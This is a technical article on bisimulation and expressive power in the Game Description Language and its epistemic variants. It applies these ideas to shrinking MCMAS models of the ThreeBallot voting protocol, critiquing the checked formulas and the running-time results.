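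Rules written in the Game Description Language generate a model. Each state is a finite set of facts, and a program can derive from the rules which actions are legal in that state and which facts hold after each joint action (Ruan and Thielscher 2011, *The Epistemic Logic Behind the Game Description Language*). In the original version of the language, every joint action has one result and the players see everything.

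The logic based on GDL has atoms for the facts and the formulas initial, terminal, legal(r, a), wins(r) and does(r, a), where r is a player and a an action. One can combine these with ¬, ∧ and ○, which means "at the next step" and corresponds to X in ATL*. Formulas are true or false of a play, including the actions the players take, and the logic has no operator for strategies. The clauses follow from the truth conditions:

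- facts: linked states satisfy the same atoms, have the same legal actions and the same winners, and agree on whether they are initial or terminal;
- steps: the same legal joint action leads from linked states to linked states.

One clause for steps is enough, because linked states have the same legal actions and each joint action has only one result.

Jiang, Perrussel and colleagues (2023) prove in *Game equivalence and expressive power of game description languages* that bisimilarity for GDL coincides with agreement on all GDL formulas. To see why agreement implies bisimilarity, say that a formula holds at a state if it is true of every play from there. Then φ holds at the state that a joint action leads to exactly if "if the players now take this joint action, then ○φ" holds at the present state. So if two states satisfy the same formulas, taking the same legal joint action from each leads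 to states that also satisfy the same formulas. This argument does not require finiteness because, unlike the Hennessy-Milner proof, it does not need to combine several formulas into one.

In the bounded version, two states are 0-bisimilar if they satisfy the clause for facts. They are (k + 1)-bisimilar if, in addition, every legal joint action leads to k-bisimilar states. Jiang and colleagues use these relations to characterise what GDL can define. A formula with k nested ○ depends only on the facts and actions up to k steps ahead. If there are finitely many atoms and actions, any property of plays that depends only on those facts and actions can be defined by a formula that lists the qualifying stretches of play. No fixed number of steps is enough to settle whether "player x eventually wins" is true, so no GDL formula defines it for all games.

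*Game Equivalence and Bisimulation for Game Description Language* (Jiang, Perrussel and colleagues, 2019) merges bisimilar states to get the smallest equivalent model, on which software can check formulas faster. In a model generated from rules, different states are different sets of facts, so no two states are bisimilar if the language has an atom for every fact. Merging therefore helps only if the language leaves out some facts.

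### Players who do not see everything

*Epistemic GDL* (2021) adds the operators K_r, for what player r knows, and C, for common knowledge. One of its examples is a version of tic-tac-toe in which players see only their own marks. A player who tries to mark a cell and fails then knows that the opponent has it. In Perrussel and colleagues' version of the logic, r cannot tell two plays apart if r cannot tell their first states apart, so K_rφ is true if φ is true of every play that starts in a state r considers possible.

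Adding the usual knowledge clauses to the bisimulation for GDL gives a relation that preserves all formulas but is stricter than the language requires. Suppose a player faces two closed boxes and may open one, and p becomes true if there is a coin inside. Both boxes in fact contain a coin. In one model, the player knows that the boxes are either both full or both empty. In the other, the player knows only that at least one box is full. In both models, the player doesn't know whether the box they open will contain a coin, so they consider the same plays possible and the formulas agree. But in the second model the player considers it possible that only the left box is full, and no state of the first model can match this, because there both boxes always give the same result.

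What the player knows about the boxes concerns two different plays from the same state, but a formula of this language is evaluated on one play at a time. Linking plays instead of states avoids this problem. Linked plays start with the same facts and the same joint action, and they stay linked when the first state of each is removed. If r cannot tell a play from one of them, that play is linked to some play that r cannot tell from the other. Jiang and colleagues designed new notions of bisimulation for the epistemic language and used them to characterise its expressive power. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Game Description Languages* (2019) also shows that a special case of such a bisimulation characterises GDL without knowledge.

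GDL-II extends the rule language with a random player and a keyword for what each player sees. Players remember everything, so a player cannot tell two courses of play apart if it made the same moves and saw the same things in both. Ruan and Thielscher prove that every finite model of knowledge can arise after a single move of some game in GDL-II. The random player picks one of the model's states, and each player then sees only which of its cells contains that state. So any two finite models of knowledge, bisimilar or not, can occur as positions in games given by their rules.

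### Tic-tac-toe with numbers

The same game can have very different rules on paper, and according to *Behavioural equivalence of game descriptions*, the way the rules describe a game can dramatically affect how general game players behave. Perrussel and colleagues give the example of Number Scrabble, which they describe as equivalent to tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns to pick a number from 1 to 9 that nobody has picked yet, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The equivalence becomes visible if one writes the numbers into the cells of a tic-tac-toe board:

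| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Centre | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Bottom | 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three different numbers from 1 to 9 do. We can link each tic-tac-toe position to the Number Scrabble position in which each player holds the numbers of the cells that the corresponding player has marked. Blank cells correspond to free numbers, so the legal moves match, and corresponding moves lead to linked positions. Three marks in a line correspond to three numbers that add up to 15, so the winners match. This argument covers all 5,478 tic-tac-toe positions without listing them.

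The two games have different atoms and different names for actions, so the clauses apply only after a translation, for example of "mark the centre" as "pick 5". Jiang and colleagues generalise bisimulation to cover equivalences between real games. Translation alone is not quite enough for the two sets of rules that Perrussel and colleagues print. When Number Scrabble is over, both players may wait, but when tic-tac-toe is over, the player whose turn it would be has no legal action. Linked final positions therefore violate the clause for facts unless tic-tac-toe also lets both players wait at the end.

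Rules can also generate positions that never occur in play, such as a board with a cross and a nought in the same cell. *Behavioural equivalence of game descriptions* introduces a submodel bisimulation, which filters out such unreachable states before comparing two games.

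## A practical use: shrinking a model of a voting protocol

A model of an election with four voters can have more than a hundred trillion states. At that size, a check may finish only if it is run on a smaller equivalent model. Belardinelli and colleagues tried this reduction on ThreeBallot, a paper voting scheme, using their bisimulation for memoryless agents with hidden information.

### Three ribbons and a receipt

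In *The ThreeBallot Voting System*, Rivest (2006) wanted a system without cryptography that would let voters check that the count included their votes, but not prove to anyone how they had voted. Each voter gets three paper ribbons, each listing all the candidates with a bubble to fill in beside each name.

- The voter marks her chosen candidate on exactly two ribbons and every other candidate on exactly one. She may pick any ribbons for this.
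- A machine checks the marks and gives her a copy of one ribbon, which she picks in secret. This is her receipt.
- All three ribbons go into the ballot box separately. After the election, officials publish every ribbon on a public bulletin board.

Each ribbon has a random ID number, so the voter can look for her receipt on the board and complain if it is missing. With n voters, each candidate receives n marks plus one for every vote, so anyone can find the result by subtracting n.

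A receipt alone does not prove how someone voted, because any pattern of marks on it is compatible with any vote. If a candidate has a mark on the receipt, the voter makes one more mark elsewhere to vote for that candidate, and none to vote against. If the candidate has no mark on the receipt, the voter makes two marks elsewhere to vote for, and one to vote against.

### The property to check

Coercion resistance means that a voter can vote as she likes while appearing to obey a coercer. Belardinelli and colleagues check a simpler condition, that an attacker, who is also a voter, has no strategy for finding out how voter i voted. The following formula should then be false:

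⟨⟨att⟩⟩F((pub ∧ vᵢ) → ⋁ⱼ K_att(chᵢ = j)).

Here att is the attacker, pub is true once the results are public, vᵢ is true once i has voted, and chᵢ = j means that i's choice is candidate j. The disjunction over all candidates j means that the attacker knows i's choice.

The printed formula is always true, because pub is false at the start, which makes the implication true there. Since the paper reports that the formula came out false in tests, the software must have checked something else. The intended goal is probably

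F(pub ∧ (vᵢ → ⋁ⱼ K_att(chᵢ = j))).

But in the model as described, the vote may stay open forever, so the attacker cannot guarantee that pub ever becomes true. This formula is therefore false however much the bulletin board reveals. A test of secrecy would have to consider only plays in which the vote eventually closes. Even then, the formula would be true only if the attacker could be certain of learning the vote, so it would not detect a leak that depends on luck.

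The paper also checks an anonymity formula, which requires that the attacker never knows voter i's choice in any reachable state. The formula is false whenever everybody votes for the same candidate, since the totals then reveal every vote. The experiments are therefore better evidence about running times than about the security of ThreeBallot.

### Three models of the same election

The agents are the voters, including the attacker, and an environment that closes the vote, copies the ribbons onto the board one at a time and publishes the result. The initial state already fixes each voter's choice and the marks on her ribbons, so a voter only decides whether to cast her vote or wait. The three models differ in how they treat the ribbons:

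- The full model has an initial state for every valid way of filling in the ribbons. The environment copies them to the board in random order, and voters can see the board throughout.
- The sorted model is the same, except that a machine first puts each voter's ribbons into a standard order.
- The counting model has no ribbons on the board. The environment adds up the marks for each candidate, and voters see the totals only after publication.

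With two candidates, a voter's ribbons can look like this:

| Her choice | Marks on the three ribbons | Arrangements in the full model | Arrangements in the sorted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both; 1 only; none | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 only; 1 only; 2 only | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | both; 2 only; none | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 only; 2 only; 1 only | 3 | 1 |

Sorting reduces each voter's 18 arrangements to 4, a factor of 4.5. With two voters, the model should therefore have about 20 times fewer states, which matches the drop from 5.9 million to 290,000 in the experiments.

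### From all arrangements to sorted ribbons

The relation Z links a state of the full model to a state of the sorted model if the voters' choices, the board and the attacker's own ribbons are the same in both, the same people have voted, and every other voter has the same ribbons, possibly in a different order. The coalition contains only the attacker, so the neighbourhoods are the sets of states she cannot tell apart.

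Take an election with the attacker, one other voter and two candidates, while the vote is open.

- Atoms. Linked states agree on the voters' choices, on who has voted and on publication.
- Knowledge. The attacker sees an empty board and her own ribbons. For all she knows, the other voter's ribbons have any of the 18 arrangements in the full model or any of the 4 in the sorted one. Each of the 18 has its sorted version as a partner, and each of the 4 is the sorted version of some arrangement.
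- Strategies. The attacker can vote or wait, and the simulator copies her action. Whatever the voter and the environment do next, they can do the same in the other model. Once the vote closes, the attacker can only wait. If the environment copies the voter's "2 only" ribbon to the fourth place on the board, it can copy the same ribbon to the same place in the other model, even if the ribbon was in a different position before.
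- Neighbourhoods. Two states with the same partner have the same board and the same attacker's ribbons, so the attacker cannot tell them apart.

Z covers only states of the full model where the attacker's own ribbons are in order. Leaving out the other states does no harm, because rearranging the attacker's ribbons throughout the full model leaves the model unchanged, so every initial state is equivalent to one that Z covers.

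### From sorted ribbons to totals

The relation between the sorted model and the counting model links two states if they agree on everything except the board and the totals in the counting model equal the number of marks on the board in the sorted model. Belardinelli and colleagues conclude that this relation is also a bisimulation for the attacker, but it fails two clauses of the definition.

The knowledge clause fails during copying. Suppose the environment has copied the other voter's three ribbons (both, 2 only, none) and none of the attacker's. In the sorted model, the attacker sees three ribbons on the board and still has her own, so she knows that the other voter chose candidate 2. In the counting model, she cannot see the totals yet, so she does not know this. The formula K_att(ch₁ = 2) is therefore true at the state in the sorted model and false at its partner in the counting model.

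This problem disappears if voters in the full and sorted models see the board only after publication. Suppose there are two other voters, one chose candidate 1 and the other candidate 2, and the results are public. In the counting model, the attacker cannot rule out that their choices were the other way round. The sorted model must have a matching state with the same board, and swapping all three ribbons between the two voters gives one. In general, the totals determine how many people voted for each candidate, so such swaps can produce the same board for any assignment of choices with the same totals.

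The neighbourhoods clause fails after publication, because two boards with the same totals are linked to one state of the counting model although the attacker can tell the boards apart. The clause ensures that a strategy has only one translation in each neighbourhood. This holds here anyway, because the attacker has no choice left once the vote closes. So when the board is hidden until publication, copying the attacker's actions still preserves all formulas about her abilities and knowledge.

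Neither failure affects the paper's two formulas. The corrected coercion formula refers to the attacker's knowledge only after publication, when she knows the same things about the votes in the sorted and counting models. The anonymity formula is false in both models.

### Running times

Belardinelli and colleagues wrote the three models for MCMAS, a program that checks formulas about agents' knowledge and strategies, and stopped each run after two hours. The table gives times and numbers of reachable states for the coercion formula with uniform strategies. The number of voters includes the attacker.

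| Voters, candidates | Full model | Sorted model | Counting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1.5 s; 5.9 million | 1.3 s; 290,000 | 0.1 s; 6,300 |
| 2, 3 | 12.8 s; 330 million | 29.0 s; 11 million | 0.4 s; 170,000 |
| 2, 4 | 3,714 s; 8.8 billion | over two hours | 1.5 s; 4.6 million |
| 3, 2 | crash | crash | 0.5 s; 93,000 |
| 3, 4 | no result | no result | 110 s; 420 million |
| 5, 2 | no result | no result | 5.7 s; 170 million |

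According to its introduction, the paper reached five voters with two candidates and three voters with four candidates, while earlier work based on process algebra reached at most three voters and two candidates. The counting model got further than the introduction says, reaching nine voters with two candidates in 140 seconds and three voters with five candidates in 49 minutes.

A smaller model was not always faster to check. With two voters and three candidates, the sorted model has 30 times fewer states than the full one but took more than twice as long. MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compressed format whose size depends on how regular the set is. Belardinelli and colleagues suggest that sorting makes these diagrams larger by tying the ribbons to each other. For the anonymity formula with three voters and three candidates, the full model took 6,456 seconds, the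 sorted one 7,101 and the counting one 4.1.

Both of MCMAS's settings for uniform strategies were unstable, with crashes and inconsistent results. For the two larger models, the researchers therefore also ran the coercion check as if the attacker could see everything. If the attacker cannot reach the goal even then, no uniform strategy can reach it. With four voters and two candidates, this full-information check took 1,292 seconds on the full model and 298 on the sorted one, while the check with uniform strategies took 1.3 seconds on the counting model.

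Only the checking of formulas was automatic. The researchers did the rest by hand and list automating it as future work. Checking formulas is also hard in theory. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) measures complexity by the length of the short description given to a tool like MCMAS, instead of by the number of states. By this measure, checking ATL formulas for memoryless agents with partial information is P^NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time.

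### Receipts, odds and bribes

All three models leave out the ribbons' ID numbers, the receipt and the voter's check of the board. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, in *Verifiability, Privacy, and Coercion-Resistance*, give an example where receipts reveal the votes completely. Suppose there are two candidates, and every voter marks both on one ribbon, neither on another and her own candidate on the last, which she copies as her receipt. The board then shows as many ribbons with both candidates marked as voters. A valid set of three contains at most one such ribbon, so every voter must have had one. Her other two ribbons were then a blank one and one marked only for her candidate, so anyone who sees her receipt knows her vote. Without receipts, two voters who chose differently could have swapped their ribbons, and the attacker would see the same board.

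Receipts also give probabilistic evidence about votes. If a voter fills in her ribbons at random within the rules and picks her receipt at random, a receipt with a mark only for candidate 2 has probability 4/9 if she voted for candidate 2 and 1/9 if she voted for candidate 1. A game structure represents what is possible but not how likely it is, so it would miss this evidence even with receipts added. Küsters and colleagues instead measure how well an observer can tell votes apart, and find that the original ThreeBallot protects privacy less well than it resists coercion.

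The attacker in the models is also weaker than a real one. Agents have no memory, and copying a ribbon to the board erases it from what its voter can see, so after publication the attacker can no longer subtract her own ribbons from the board. In a real election with two voters and a tie, each voter would know how the other voted.

The attacker in these models also gives no one instructions. Rivest describes an attack in which a vote buyer tells a voter exactly how to mark all three ribbons and pays only if all three patterns appear on the board. Because of this attack, he came to regard ThreeBallot as more of an academic proposal than a practical one. Rivest and Smith, in *Three Voting Protocols*, reply that the attack fails if there are many more voters than ways to mark a ribbon, since every pattern will then probably appear anyway. The largest experiment with four candidates doesn't meet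 this condition, because it had four voters and there were 16 ways to mark a ribbon. The counting model's board has no patterns, so it cannot represent the attack. Checking for the attack would require the sorted model, which was sometimes slower than the full one.
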